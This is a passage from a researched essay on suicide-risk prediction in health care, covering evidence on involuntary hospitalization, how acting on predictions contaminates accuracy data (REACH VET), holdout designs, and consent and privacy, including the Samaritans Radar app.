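These figures apply only to "judgment calls", the estimated 43% of evaluated patients whom some physicians would hospitalize and others would release. The method can't show how hospitalization affects patients whom every physician would hospitalize. The sample also excludes people who had been evaluated before and anyone under 18 or over 64.

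Emanuel and colleagues looked for reasons for the increase in deaths. Hospitalization reduced earnings by about $1,100 in the following quarter, and it raised the use of homeless shelters by 1.5 percentage points in the following month among people who had not used one in the past year. It did not lead to more outpatient care. Lost wages can't easily explain the deaths, because deaths also rose among people held for five days or less, and the researchers found no clear loss of earnings in that group. Another possibility is that people who stop using drugs in the hospital lose their tolerance and overdose afterward. The evidence for this was weak, but the study counts suicides and overdoses together, so its results can't be used to determine how much hospitalization affects suicide alone.

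### How strong are the objections?

The researchers compared patients who happened to see different physicians, rather than comparing hospitalized patients with released ones. This makes a criticism from the writer Freddie deBoer less serious. In *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, he points out that serious mental illness was much more common among hospitalized patients than among those released, so the hospitalized patients might have done worse anyway.

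He also doubts that chance decides which physician a patient sees. A triage nurse might steer the hardest cases to certain doctors, for example. In Aftab's *Q&A with Pim Welle on the New York Fed Staff Report*, Welle replies that the claim covers only first evaluations within a shift. The researchers checked whether patients' characteristics, including the reason for the evaluation, predicted how strict their physician was, and found no clear relationship. That is reassuring, although a nurse might notice something the records don't show.

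deBoer's better objection is that physicians do more than decide whom to hospitalize. One who releases many patients may also be better at calming them or arranging follow-up care. If so, some of the apparent harm of hospitalization is really the benefit of seeing a good physician. Emanuel and colleagues note that a different team treats patients once they are on the ward, and that strict and lenient physicians' hospitalized patients received similar treatment there. But that doesn't show what happened to the patients who went home, who are the ones this objection concerns.

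Another problem is that the researchers dropped all voluntary admissions from the data. Some of these patients may have chosen to enter the hospital after a physician decided not to force them, and lenient physicians probably had more such patients. Dropping them would make release look safer than it was if they were at unusually high risk, or more dangerous than it was if they were unusually willing to accept help.

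Allowing for chance, the true increase in deaths could be as small as 0.2 percentage points. The study also covered only one county, which had a high rate of hospitalization. Where doctors hospitalize fewer people, the patients they could reasonably either admit or send home are probably sicker and may benefit more from a hospital stay.

I would not treat a doubling of deaths as established. But the study is the best available evidence on borderline cases, and it does not support the idea that hospitalizing more of these patients makes people safer.

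A program that used a score to force people into the hospital would have little room for error. Before REACH VET, about 25 in 10,000 veterans in the top 0.1% of predicted risk died by suicide within six months. The estimated increase in Allegheny County is 100 deaths per 10,000 people hospitalized, although that figure comes from a different population and includes overdoses. Even if hospitalization prevented all of those veterans' suicides, an increase in deaths a quarter as large as the Allegheny County estimate would cancel the benefit.

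### Police visits and school software

A police welfare check is more intrusive than a phone call but less so than admission to a locked ward. Officers go to see whether a person is safe, and they may then leave or take the person to a hospital. Whether these visits do more good than harm depends on how often they prevent a death and how often they lead to an injury, an arrest or a shooting. News reports of visits that end badly aren't enough to estimate these rates, which also require a count of all visits.

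The closest evidence comes from another part of the Allegheny County study. A county official must approve a relative's request before police pick someone up, and some officials approve 73% of requests while others approve 95%. Emanuel and colleagues used these differences to estimate the effect of being taken in for an evaluation. They found no significant effect on deaths or violent crime charges, but the estimates were extremely imprecise and in the direction of harm. The estimates also cover the whole process of pickup and evaluation, so they are weak evidence about the effect of a visit in which an officer knocks, talks and leaves.

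School monitoring software can start the same chain of events. It scans the documents, emails and searches in pupils' school accounts for signs of self-harm, violence or other trouble, and alerts staff. In 2025 the Associated Press reported on records from Lawrence, Kansas, where one such product, Gaggle, had raised more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 that homework had set off. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary psychiatric examinations, about one for every seven alerts.

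The third of alerts that deserve some attention can't be compared with REACH VET's much lower PPV, because an official can decide that an essay is worrying without knowing whether the pupil would have attempted suicide. School leaders credit the software with saving lives, and some of the pupils it flags are surely in danger. But without a comparison to similar schools that don't use it, they can't know how many of those pupils a friend, parent or teacher would have helped anyway.

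The number of false alarms matters less than how adults respond to them. A counselor can ask a pupil about a flagged poem in five minutes and apologize for the interruption, but an involuntary examination is much harder to undo. In Florida, as Welle notes, a police officer can start a 72-hour hold without a clinician. Chatbot companies that refer users to the police risk causing the same kind of harm, usually with less information about the person.

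### Who gets hurt

Responding to a flag can harm both false positives, people who would not have had the event, and true positives, people who would have. The two groups face different harms, which need different remedies.

People flagged by mistake (false positives) get no benefit from the response, and they may lose time, sleep, wages or trust in their doctor. A forced hospital stay can also bring stigma, housing problems and a greater risk of losing custody of a child. Each harm may be small, but the harms can add up because false positives vastly outnumber true positives. A program can reduce the total harm by raising the threshold for a flag, improving the model or choosing a gentler response.

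The quality of the response matters most for true positives, because they have the most to gain or lose. Someone close to a suicide attempt who has a frightening encounter with police may decide never to tell anyone about suicidal thoughts again. Emanuel and colleagues cite a study in which patients who felt coerced during a psychiatric admission were more likely to attempt suicide after discharge, though sicker patients may also be more likely to experience coercion. A more accurate model would not prevent this kind of harm, so the program has to change what happens after a flag.

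The worst harm a response can do is cause the event in someone who was flagged but would not otherwise have had it. If the difference in self-harm in the Suicide Prevention Outreach Trial was real, contact from the program led some patients to harm themselves who would not have done so under usual care.

### Doing nothing can also cost lives

These harms could become an excuse for leaving people alone, which also harms people. In the outreach trial, 162 patients who received only usual care harmed themselves. About one in 90 of the borderline patients whom physicians released in Allegheny County died by suicide or overdose within three months. Studies of side effects rarely include deaths that follow a warning sign to which nobody responded.

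Some people owe their lives to a forced hospital stay. deBoer believes he is one of them, and Welle accepts that such people exist. *Taking an Evidence-Based Approach to Involuntary Psychiatric Hospitalization* calls the practice "potentially lifesaving," though it questions the evidence. The Allegheny County results don't apply to the clearest cases, in which every physician would hospitalize the patient.

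Health systems also cannot wait for proof that each response prevents deaths. Even VHA would need decades of data to detect a 10% reduction in suicides among flagged patients. If its outreach does achieve that reduction, suspending it until there is enough data would lead to more suicides every year. A rule that forbids any response without proof of benefit therefore also risks harm, and that harm is harder to see than harm caused by a response.

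The arithmetic that makes a score a poor reason for coercion can justify coercion when the danger is clear. Suppose a man tells his sister that he intends to kill himself tonight, and his risk of dying by suicide is 20%. If a visit would halve that risk, it would save one life for every ten such visits. Even a police visit with a serious chance of going wrong could be worth making if nobody else can get there in time. For a patient who is only on REACH VET's monthly list, halving the risk would save one life for every 3,700 visits. A clinician should phone that patient, ask how things are going, and stop calling if the calls are making things worse.

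## How acting on predictions distorts the data used to judge them

When a model flags a patient and a clinician's phone call then prevents a suicide attempt, the patient's record looks like that of someone who was never going to make one. Anyone who later checks the model's accuracy will count the flag as a false positive. This is *label contamination*, in which the response to a prediction changes the recorded outcomes that people use to test the model and train its successor.

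### Untreated and treated risk

As in the formula for break-even risk, p is a flagged patient's untreated risk and r is the share of events the response prevents. The treated risk, the probability of the event if staff respond, is p × (1 − r). Nobody can observe the same patient's outcome both with and without the response.

Suppose a program flags n people whose average untreated risk is p, so its PPV would be p if nobody responded. Staff reach a share u of these people, called the uptake. There will be u × n × p × (1 − r) events among the people they reach and (1 − u) × n × p among the rest. Adding the two and dividing by n gives

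observed PPV = untreated PPV × (1 − u × r)

This assumes that the patients staff reach have the same average untreated risk as those they don't. If the patients in the most danger are the least likely to answer the phone, the response prevents fewer events and the distortion is smaller.

If 1,000 flagged people each have a 10% risk of attempting suicide without a response, 100 would make an attempt. If staff reach everyone and prevent half of those attempts, 50 people will make one, and the observed positive predictive value (PPV) will be 5% instead of 10%. An evaluator would count the other 950 people as false positives, although 50 of them would have attempted suicide without the program.

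Sensitivity falls too. If another 100 people attempt suicide without having been flagged, the response lowers the model's sensitivity from 50% (100 out of 200) to 33% (50 out of 150), although the model hasn't changed. If the response prevented every attempt among the people flagged, both the PPV and the sensitivity would be zero.

A program can therefore seem to get less accurate as its staff get better at preventing attempts. If a successful contact prevents 17% of attempts, the rise in VHA's uptake from about a third in 2017 to 88% in 2021 would by itself have lowered the observed PPV by about a tenth.

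### Retraining on contaminated data

Developers use the same records to build the next model. In the example, a model trained on records from after the launch would score these people at 5%, because 5% of people like them attempted suicide. If the program responds only to risks above 8%, it would stop flagging them. Their risk would return to 10%, which means 50 more attempts for every 1,000 people.

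In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2021), Liley, Emerson and colleagues analyze what happens when developers keep replacing a model in this way, which they call naive updating. The new model estimates each person's risk while staff are still acting on the old score, so the estimate no longer applies once the new score replaces the old one. They compare this to a country that vaccinates widely against flu because of a risk assessment. Flu becomes less common, and a new assessment then suggests that vaccination is unnecessary.

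Acting on predictions can also distort the apparent effect of a single predictor. Suppose a score shows that a drug raises the risk of an emergency hospital admission, and doctors respond by taking patients off it. If developers then fit a new model to the patients' original prescriptions and their later admissions, the drug will look safer than it is.

In the suicide example, the third model would learn from data on people who had lost their help, so it would score them at 10% and flag them again. The fourth would score them at 5% because they had received help again. The score would keep alternating, and people would get help only every other round.

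A more gradual response leads to a different result. Suppose staff do more for people with higher scores, so that the share of attempts they prevent is five times the score (half at a score of 10%, a quarter at 5%). Successive models would give these people scores of 10%, 5%, 7.5%, 6.25% and 6.9%, eventually settling at 6.7%. The model then looks perfectly calibrated, because 6.7% of people with that score attempt suicide. But their untreated risk is still 10%, and they are worse off than when staff acted on the original score, which reduced their risk to 5%.

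Liley and colleagues prove that which of these happens depends on how strongly the response reacts to the score. The scores keep oscillating if raising the score by one percentage point near the balance point lowers the resulting risk by a point or more. In the gradual example, the same increase lowers the risk by only half a point. Their proof assumes that developers train each model only on data from the latest period. Including older data would probably dampen the swings, but the model would still estimate a mixture of treated and untreated risk.

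Better statistical methods don't remove this distortion. Liley and colleagues construct a case in which developers' methods improve with each update while their models' measured performance gets worse. A health system that relied on those measurements might reject a better model.

### When harm makes a model look accurate

The formula also works for responses that do harm, with a negative r. If a response raised self-harm by 29%, as online skills training appeared to do in the Suicide Prevention Outreach Trial, about 129 of 1,000 people with a 10% untreated risk would harm themselves. The observed PPV would rise from 10% to 12.9%, and an evaluator looking only at accuracy would mistake the harm for better prediction.

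van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical cancer center that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumor is growing, and reserves radiotherapy for the patients it expects to live longest, those with slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the center now withholds it from the patients who would have benefited.

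As an invented example, suppose half of the patients have slow-growing tumors and half have fast-growing ones. Among those with slow-growing tumors, 60% survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Among those with fast-growing tumors, 40% survive with it and 20% without it. When the center stops treating the second group, overall survival falls from 50% to 40%. The model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the difference in survival between the two groups has grown.

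Suicide-risk programs usually give more help to high-risk patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that, for programs like these, the meaning of a change in AUC depends on what help patients received before the program began. Their result assumes that patients differ in only one yes-or-no characteristic and that nothing else changes over time.

| Before the model | With the model | If the AUC falls | If the AUC rises |
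|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets the response | Only high-risk patients get it | The response helps them | The response harms them |
| Everyone gets the response | Only high-risk patients get it | Other patients have lost useful help | Other patients have escaped a harmful response |

REACH VET is close to the first row, so a falling AUC could be good news. A hospital is in the second row if it used to assess everyone after self-harm and now uses a score to decide whom to assess. A falling AUC at that hospital would mean that patients with low scores are coming to harm.

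van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before launch and afterward, when it guides treatment, then using it has not changed patients' outcomes. Health systems often take good calibration after launch as reassurance. For a program meant to prevent the events it predicts, it is a sign of failure.

### Attempts that staff would not otherwise hear about

Outreach can also change which events staff record. Suppose 100 flagged patients would attempt suicide without outreach, and staff would learn of a third of the attempts and record 33. Now suppose outreach prevents 17 attempts but also leads patients to talk to staff more often, so staff learn of 40% of the remaining 83. They will still record 33. If they learn of half, they will record about 42, and the program will appear to have caused nine attempts even though it prevented 17.

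This *detection bias* can hide a program's benefit while making its model look more accurate. It can also grow when the model is retrained. Flagged people have more contact with staff, so more of their attempts are recorded, and the retrained model gives even higher scores to people whom staff already see often. People who have lost touch with the health system would then rank lower still.

In other programs, the response determines whether there is any outcome to record. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated models that advise doctors not to order laboratory tests with predictable results. When doctors follow the advice, the tests whose results the model predicted with the most confidence are never run, so it can be judged only on the difficult cases. The measured AUC was up to 20% too low, and the researchers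 warn that this might lead a hospital to shut down a useful tool. Monitors that block an AI agent's actions leave a similar gap in the data, since nobody sees what a blocked action would have done.

### How much contamination is there in REACH VET?

Harris and colleagues' monthly PPV for suicide, 0.054%, comes from 2018, when clinicians were already calling flagged veterans. The table shows what the PPV would have been without the program if the program had prevented various shares of the suicides among flagged patients.

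| Share of suicides prevented (u × r) | Untreated PPV | Flags per suicide | Suicides prevented each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.054% | 1,850 | 0 |
| 17% | 0.065% | 1,540 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 0.11% | 930 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 0.54% | 185 | 31 |
| 99% | 5.4% | 19 | 337 |

Outreach would have had to prevent nine in ten suicides among flagged patients to hide a positive predictive value (PPV) of even 1 in 185. That would have cut suicides among all VHA patients by about 15%. It would have had to prevent 337 suicides a month to hide a PPV of 5.4%, nearly twice as many as actually occurred among all 6.3 million patients.

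Records from before the program provide a more direct test. McCarthy and colleagues applied the model to patients from 2014 and 2015, when nobody was acting on the scores, so the suicide rate among patients in the top 0.1% estimates the untreated PPV. That rate was 0.25% over six months, or one patient in 400. During the program, the rate was 0.28%. If outreach were preventing enough suicides to make an accurate model look inaccurate, the rate should have been much higher before the program than during it.

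Chance could hide a modest effect in these figures, since the rate during the program was 1.10 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.5. A rise in veterans' underlying risk could also hide an effect, but the rate in the next tier down fell slightly over the same years. In the later study by Dent and colleagues, the most favorable interval, at 24 months, includes reductions of up to 32%. A reduction that large would put the untreated monthly PPV at 0.079%, or one correct flag in about 1,260.

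In VHA's data from before the program, patients in the top 0.1% died by suicide in the first month at 33 times the average rate, compared with about 19 times in 2018. It is more likely that the model had aged and that the 2018 figure, based on about 17 deaths, was low by chance than that outreach had a larger effect. If outreach explained the whole drop, it would have prevented about 42% of suicides among flagged patients, which is hard to reconcile with the death rates above. Even then, only about one flag in 1,100 would have been correct without outreach.

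Outreach could distort data on attempts more than data on deaths. McCarthy and colleagues found only a 5% reduction in documented attempts and no effect on deaths, so Harris and colleagues discount the effect of outreach on their results. Meerwijk, Finlay and Harris (2025), in *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*, use the same evidence to argue that the effect on their 2021 data was probably small.

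But that 5% reduction is absolute, not relative. If 15% of flagged patients had a recorded attempt within six months despite outreach, a 5-point reduction would mean outreach had prevented a quarter of the attempts. The monthly PPV for attempts or deaths would then have been about 7% without treatment, rather than the 5.2% that Harris and colleagues measured. With the more believable 2-point reduction, it would have been about 5.9%. Detection bias has the opposite effect, so the measured PPV could be too high or too low overall.

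Meerwijk and colleagues recalculated the model's coefficients using data from five months of 2021, about four years after launch, and did not correct for outreach. The resulting distortion is probably modest. In the 2017 model, a psychiatric discharge within the past month multiplies a patient's odds of suicide by about 4.2. If clinicians reached 88% of flagged patients and prevented 17% of events among them, retraining would lower a multiplier of that size to no lower than about 3.6. The drop would be smaller if many discharged patients were not flagged.

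Their main comparison is even less likely to be distorted, because both models used the same contaminated data. Among veterans involved with the courts, jails or prisons, the PPV was 12.4% for a model trained only on that group and 11.7% for one trained on all patients, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### REACH VET 2.0 and ordinary drift

VHA's current model may have the same problem. Its developers used data from 2016 to 2019, and every facility had its full list of flagged patients by February 2017. If the data cover all four calendar years, nearly three quarters of the period came after that point. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's summary does not mention adjusting for the effects of outreach.

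The distortion is probably small so far. If outreach prevented 17% of suicides among flagged patients, the data would be missing fewer than one of about 180 deaths a month. But all the missing deaths would be among the patients the old model ranked highest, so the new model might rank similar patients slightly too low. The distortion could be larger in future versions, because they will be trained on data from years in which clinicians reached far more of the flagged patients.

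Developers could look for this contamination by training one model on data from before February 2017 and another on later data, then checking whether the second model gives lower scores to the kinds of patients the program flags. A difference would not prove contamination, because the patterns in patient data also change over time for reasons unrelated to the program.

*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of drift. In *covariate shift*, the patients or their records change, as when American hospitals switched to new diagnosis codes in 2015. In *concept drift*, the relationship between the predictors and the outcome changes, as it may have done for suicide during the COVID-19 pandemic. Contamination looks like concept drift, but the program itself causes the change.

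The distinction matters because retraining on recent data, the usual fix for drift, builds contamination into the new model. Xiong and colleagues propose a way to retrain less often by combining models from past years with a current one. Their method chooses a combination that should perform well under a range of plausible future changes. In suicide-risk data from two health systems, its accuracy declined more slowly than that of competing methods. It might also limit contamination by giving weight to models from before the program's launch, but it cannot distinguish patients who were never in danger from those the program protected.

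The pattern of errors can help distinguish drift from the effects of outreach. Drift should affect unflagged patients as well. Errors caused by outreach should begin when the program launches, appear mainly among flagged patients, and be largest where staff reach the most people. If a model overestimates risk only for flagged patients, and mostly at facilities with high uptake, the program is probably preventing events.

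### Measuring untreated risk without withholding help

The simplest way to avoid contaminating the data is to run the model before launch without showing clinicians its predictions, as Vanderbilt did. Developers can get similar information sooner by applying the model to old records. A silent run delays any benefit, and it measures the risk when no one acts on the predictions only for that time and place. For example, when Vanderbilt's model was moved to its neurology clinics, its predictions were far too high.

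Even data from untreated patients can't show how many events a program will prevent. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020) explain in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* that the number of correct flags in such data is only an upper limit. If a response prevents half of the events among flagged patients, regardless of who they are, acting on a model with 100 correct flags will prevent 50 events, and acting on one with 80 will prevent 40. But some high-risk patients may be unlikely to respond to help, and acting on a model that mostly finds those patients could prevent fewer events even if the model has more correct flags.

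Repeated flags make old records even less useful. The response to a patient's first flag may change their later health, visits and scores. Schuler and colleagues point out that the number of possible histories doubles with each new prediction. A patient scored monthly for a year could have any of 4,096 sequences of flags, and untreated records show what happens under only one of them, the sequence with no flags. Counting only each patient's first flag partly solves this problem, but most of REACH VET's flags are repeats.

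In a staggered rollout, like the one in Stumbo and colleagues' trial, clinics still waiting for the model provide data on patients whose care its predictions haven't affected. However, those clinics get the model later, and this source of data ends once the last clinic starts using it. VHA launched REACH VET so quickly that it largely missed the chance to collect such data.

VHA may have had another opportunity for comparison when it changed models in June 2025. Some patients whom the old model would have flagged are no longer on the list. VHA could keep calculating the old scores and compare those patients with similar ones from before the switch, though it would need to account for any outreach they had already received.

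*Regression discontinuity* also requires no change to anyone's care. Researchers compare patients just above the threshold with patients just below it, who have almost the same predicted risk but don't get the response. REACH VET suits this method well because its threshold differs between facilities.

However, researchers can learn little from this method about patients far above the threshold, and they need a great many patients near it. Some patients just below the threshold one month will be above it the next, and researchers can't simply drop them. McCarthy and colleagues excluded people from their lower tier if they entered the top tier within six months, which removed many of the patients who got worse.

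Researchers can also record what help each patient received and estimate what would have happened without it. For this they need similar patients who didn't get help, and a program that helps most flagged patients leaves very few. In March 2017 clinicians tried to contact only 43% of flagged veterans, which left many others for comparison. By September 2021 they tried to contact 99%, according to McCarthy. The patients they failed to reach probably differed in important ways from those who answered.

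If trials have already measured the effect of the response, researchers can estimate the untreated PPV by dividing the observed PPV by 1 − u × r. With an uptake (u) of 88% and the emergency department trials' range of 3% to 29% for r, REACH VET's PPV of 5.2% for attempts or deaths would be between 5.3% and 7.0% without treatment. This calculation takes little work, but it assumes that the calls work as well for veterans flagged by a model as they did for people who had just attempted suicide.

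### Holdout groups

A *holdout group* is a randomly chosen set of people whom the program would normally flag but who don't receive the response. Because the choice is random, the group gives an unbiased estimate of untreated risk at all levels of predicted risk. Comparing it with the other flagged patients also shows whether the response works.

Corbin and colleagues propose that when a score crosses the threshold, the alert software withhold the alert with a small, known probability. If that probability is 5%, each withheld case counts as 20 cases in the analysis. In their simulations, this method recovered the model's true AUC. However, the estimate is noisier because a few withheld cases carry so much weight.

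For REACH VET, a 10% holdout would include about 630 patients a month. At the 2018 rates, about four patients in the holdout would die by suicide each year, so it would take about six years to observe 25 deaths and estimate the untreated suicide rate to within roughly 20%. Attempts are much more common, so the group would have about 390 attempts or deaths a year. That would be enough to detect a 17% reduction from outreach within a year or two, even allowing for patients who appear on the list repeatedly.

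The researchers would need to count attempts in a way that doesn't depend on staff contact, such as by counting hospital treatments for self-harm. Otherwise, staff would hear about fewer attempts in the holdout group because nobody had called the people in it.

If outreach prevents 17% of events, this holdout would lead to about 65 more attempts or deaths a year, including about one death. If outreach has no effect, the holdout would not harm patients and could free staff for more useful work.

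A program can reduce this drawback by randomizing only near the threshold. VHA could continue to flag everyone in the top 0.05% of predicted risk, about 3,140 patients, and choose another 3,140 by lottery from the 6,280 who rank next. Clinicians would make as many calls as they do now, and the patients at highest risk would all get one. But VHA would learn nothing from the lottery about untreated risk in the top 0.05%, where contamination is likely to matter most.

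### Is it ethical to withhold the response?

A health system that uses a holdout group knows that the patients in it are at elevated risk and deliberately doesn't call them. If one of them dies, the family will take little comfort in the usefulness of the data. Clinicians could reasonably object, as health system leaders did to longer delays in Stumbo and colleagues' trial.

This objection would be decisive if there were good evidence that the response saves lives, but there is none for REACH VET, and one kind of outreach in the Suicide Prevention Outreach Trial may have increased self-harm. A patient in a holdout group might therefore miss out on help or avoid harm. VHA already withholds the response from everyone just below its cutoff, mainly because staff time is limited. A lottery among patients with nearly equal scores would be at least as fair to them as a cutoff, and it would let VHA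 test whether the calls are worth making.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji et al., 2025) argues that introducing a prediction model is a change in policy, and that institutions should judge it by its effects on decisions and outcomes. It cites a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University in which advising guided by student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. The university could not have learned this by measuring how accurate its predictions were. A health system that launches a program for everyone at once is also trying something unproven on its patients, but without a trial, it is hard to learn from the results.

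Liu and colleagues also stress that a model should be compared with what an institution would do without it. Patients in a holdout group should therefore receive ordinary care. They should keep their appointments and treatment, and a clinician who is worried about one of them should be free to call, even though such calls make the comparison harder to interpret. Patients who have said they intend to kill themselves, or who have just made an attempt, should be excluded from the random assignment. Excluding them limits what the study can show, because recent attempts are among the strongest predictors in the model and many of these patients will be near the top of the list.

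An independent board should monitor outcomes for everyone in the lottery and be able to stop it early. The case for a holdout weakens as evidence grows that the calls help. Once a trial has shown that they prevent attempts, VHA should call everyone it can and use the trial's result to correct its accuracy figures, even if a holdout would give more precise ones.

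## Consent, notice and privacy

VHA scores more than six million patients every month without first asking any of them. People who debate whether this needs consent are often talking about different things, because a program like REACH VET involves four separate permissions:

- to use a person's data
- to compute a risk score from the data
- to contact the person because of the score
- to tell somebody else about it

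A patient can reasonably consent to some uses of her information and refuse others. She may not mind if her hospital keeps a list of her prescriptions or uses software to score it for suicide risk. She may welcome a call from her therapist but be horrified if the hospital phones her husband.

A program can inform people without giving them a choice. *Notice* means telling people that the program exists and what it does. *Consent* means letting them decide whether to be included, either by opting in beforehand or by opting out of a program that includes them by default.

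### What the health programs told patients

Under REACH VET, a veteran gets individual notice when a clinician calls and mentions the flag. By then, VHA has already used the veteran's records, computed a score and passed the name to staff.

*Patient expectations of and experiences with a suicide risk identification algorithm* (Yarborough, Stumbo and colleagues, 2022) describes two civilian pilots in which staff told patients even less. HealthPartners ran the Mental Health Research Network's model each month on people in its case management program. Case managers phoned those in the top 2.5% of predicted risk and gave them a standard suicide-risk assessment. At a Kaiser Permanente clinic in Washington State, the medical record flagged patients in the top 5% before their appointments. Staff at both places deliberately didn't mention the model, because the flag only supplemented their usual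 risk assessment.

Of the 20 Washington patients interviewed, 16 usually filled out depression questionnaires at their visits and expected to talk about suicide. That is a fair reason to keep the conversation routine, but a weaker reason for not telling patients about the score. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, points out that patients who know their records are electronic may still feel uncomfortable if nobody told them about extra screening unrelated to their visit. A general notice to all patients would take little effort and wouldn't reveal who had been flagged.

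### Why researchers didn't ask for consent

McCarthy and colleagues evaluated REACH VET as part of VHA's operations. VHA did not classify the evaluation as research, so it was exempt from ethics board review and informed consent.

There was a good case for not asking each patient for consent. The evaluation changed nobody's care, used records VHA already held, and covered 173,313 people, some of whom had died. Requiring consent would also have excluded many of the veterans whom clinicians couldn't reach, making the results less reliable.

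Classifying the work as operations rather than research is harder to defend. US regulations define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. McCarthy and colleagues published their evaluation in a medical journal and concluded that "clinical programs using predictive modeling can support care enhancements and risk reduction", which is a general claim. An ethics board could have reviewed the study and still waived consent.

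The distinction between operations and research also gives health systems an incentive not to test their programs. A health system can start phoning thousands of patients because of an untested score and call it operations, but if it phones a random half of them to find out whether the calls help, it will usually need an ethics board's approval and either consent or a waiver.

An ethics board reviewed Vanderbilt's trial of pop-ups and icons and waived consent. Walsh and colleagues had argued that clinicians might reasonably disagree with an alert and decide not to assess the patient, whereas asking for consent might itself prompt an assessment. This is convincing as a point about the experiment, because someone who has just read a form about suicide-risk alerts is likely to bring up the subject, and the trial could not then have measured the effect of the alerts themselves.

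Patients may have had an interest in being asked for consent, even though asking would have spoiled the trial's results. US rules also require that a study with a consent waiver pose no more than minimal risk, and that researchers tell participants about it afterward when appropriate. The risk was probably minimal, since clinicians could still assess anyone. The concern about spoiling the results doesn't rule out a notice in the waiting room or a letter after the trial.

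Stumbo and colleagues obtained a waiver of consent for their trial in three health systems because seeking consent from about 395,000 patients would be impractical, and because the analysis of effectiveness uses only data that the health systems collect anyway. The number of patients doesn't make notice impractical, since health systems routinely send notices to all their patients. The second reason justifies only the use of records without consent. It doesn't address the trial's main effect on patients, which is that a flag can lead a clinician to ask about suicide after the patient has skipped the question or answered no.

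### What patients want

Yarborough and Stumbo held focus groups and surveyed 1,357 members of a large health system. These patients supported the use of their records to predict suicide risk, at least hypothetically, but all the groups worried about privacy. They wanted the results shown only to clinicians they trusted, and feared stigma and damage to their relationship with their clinician.

In 2020, Yarborough and colleagues interviewed 62 patients, 20 from each of the two pilots and 22 from a Kaiser system that had not yet adopted a model. Forty-two reacted positively to the models, 12 were ambivalent and eight were opposed. Many saw no difference between predicting suicide and predicting cancer or heart disease. Fifty found it acceptable for a health system to contact people at risk.

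The patients strongly preferred to be contacted by a therapist they already knew who was trained in assessing suicide risk. A minority would accept a primary care doctor if they had a good relationship with that doctor. Some liked the idea of an email, which would give them time to think before replying.

Thirteen patients feared that contact could cause anxiety or suicidal thoughts, and 13 feared that it could lead to coercion or legal trouble. One person raised both concerns, so 25 of the 62 raised at least one. A review that Yarborough and colleagues cite offers some reassurance about the first fear, since it found that talking about suicide may reduce suicidal thoughts rather than cause them. The second fear is harder to dismiss because some of these patients had been through an involuntary hospital stay or a police welfare check, and the evidence on coercion in borderline cases supports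 their concern.

The interviews probably make the models look more popular than they are. At the Kaiser system without a model, 97% of those eligible for an interview had reported suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire, so they had already been willing to tell someone. HealthPartners patients were eligible only after speaking with a case manager. People who hide their thoughts or don't answer the phone may feel differently. The interviewers also couldn't ask patients in the pilots how it felt to be flagged, because most didn't know they had been.

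Companies such as Equifax sell data about bankruptcies, arrests and divorces, which might help a model identify people in crisis. *Acceptability of linking individual credit, financial, and public records data* (Penfold, Yoo and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey about this more intrusive use of data. The researchers wrote to 7,720 members of Kaiser Permanente Washington and offered $25 for completing the survey, but only 743 took part.

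| Outside data used to predict suicide risk | Acceptable | Potentially acceptable | Not acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 21% | 47% | 32% |
| Legal | 35% | 42% | 23% |
| Family | 47% | 34% | 17% |

Penfold and colleagues conclude that linking such data is "socially acceptable". For financial data, that conclusion depends on counting "potentially acceptable" as acceptance, because only about a fifth of respondents accepted the linkage outright.

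The survey also asked people to choose between hypothetical programs with different rules. The answers suggested two groups, with about 65% willing to have outside data linked to their health records and 35% strongly preferring a model that used health records alone. The groups differed most in trust. Among those who answered, 68% of the willing group trusted Kaiser at least a fair amount with financial, legal and family data, compared with 3% of the other group.

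Both groups disliked programs that would alert an emergency contact as well as the doctor. In the private group, the results imply odds of more than four to one in favor of a program that alerted only the patient. Both groups also preferred a program that asked permission every time it used the data, and least liked one that asked only once.

Participants in smaller studies also wanted control over personal data. In *Exploring the Perspectives of Pediatric Health Care Providers, Youth Patients, and Caregivers*, nine young patients and one caregiver wanted health systems to get explicit consent before using personal data in a model. Some clinicians in the study suggested letting patients opt in or out. Focus groups in *Perspectives on Health Data Sharing Among Patients* did not agree on whether an opt-in or opt-out system is better, but people with mental illness set stricter conditions for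 accepting an opt-out system than people with physical illnesses did.

Clinicians may feel more strongly that they have a duty to look for suicide risk. In *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare*, 73% of 40 clinicians and administrators thought health systems had a responsibility to monitor it using records and insurance claims.

### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans, a British charity best known for its telephone helpline, launched an app called Samaritans Radar on October 29, 2014. People who signed up gave it access to their Twitter feeds. The app searched the tweets of everyone they followed for phrases such as "hate myself" and "need someone to talk to" (BBC, *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app*). When it found one, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and advice on how to offer support.

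The Samaritans Radar app searched the tweets of people who had not signed up for it, and it never notified them. Critics put their number at nearly 2 million (Basu and Jones, 2015, *Samaritans Radar*). When Radar flagged someone, it directly alerted a third party, who might be a close friend, a stranger or a stalker, but did not contact the flagged person.

Many of the objections came from people with mental illness who used Twitter to support one another. They worried that the app would show bullies when these users were most vulnerable. Nonprofit Quarterly (2014) reported that a petition to withdraw the app drew 1,200 signatures, and that one signer wrote that vulnerable people now had to choose between "self-censoring or withdrawing entirely from Twitter".

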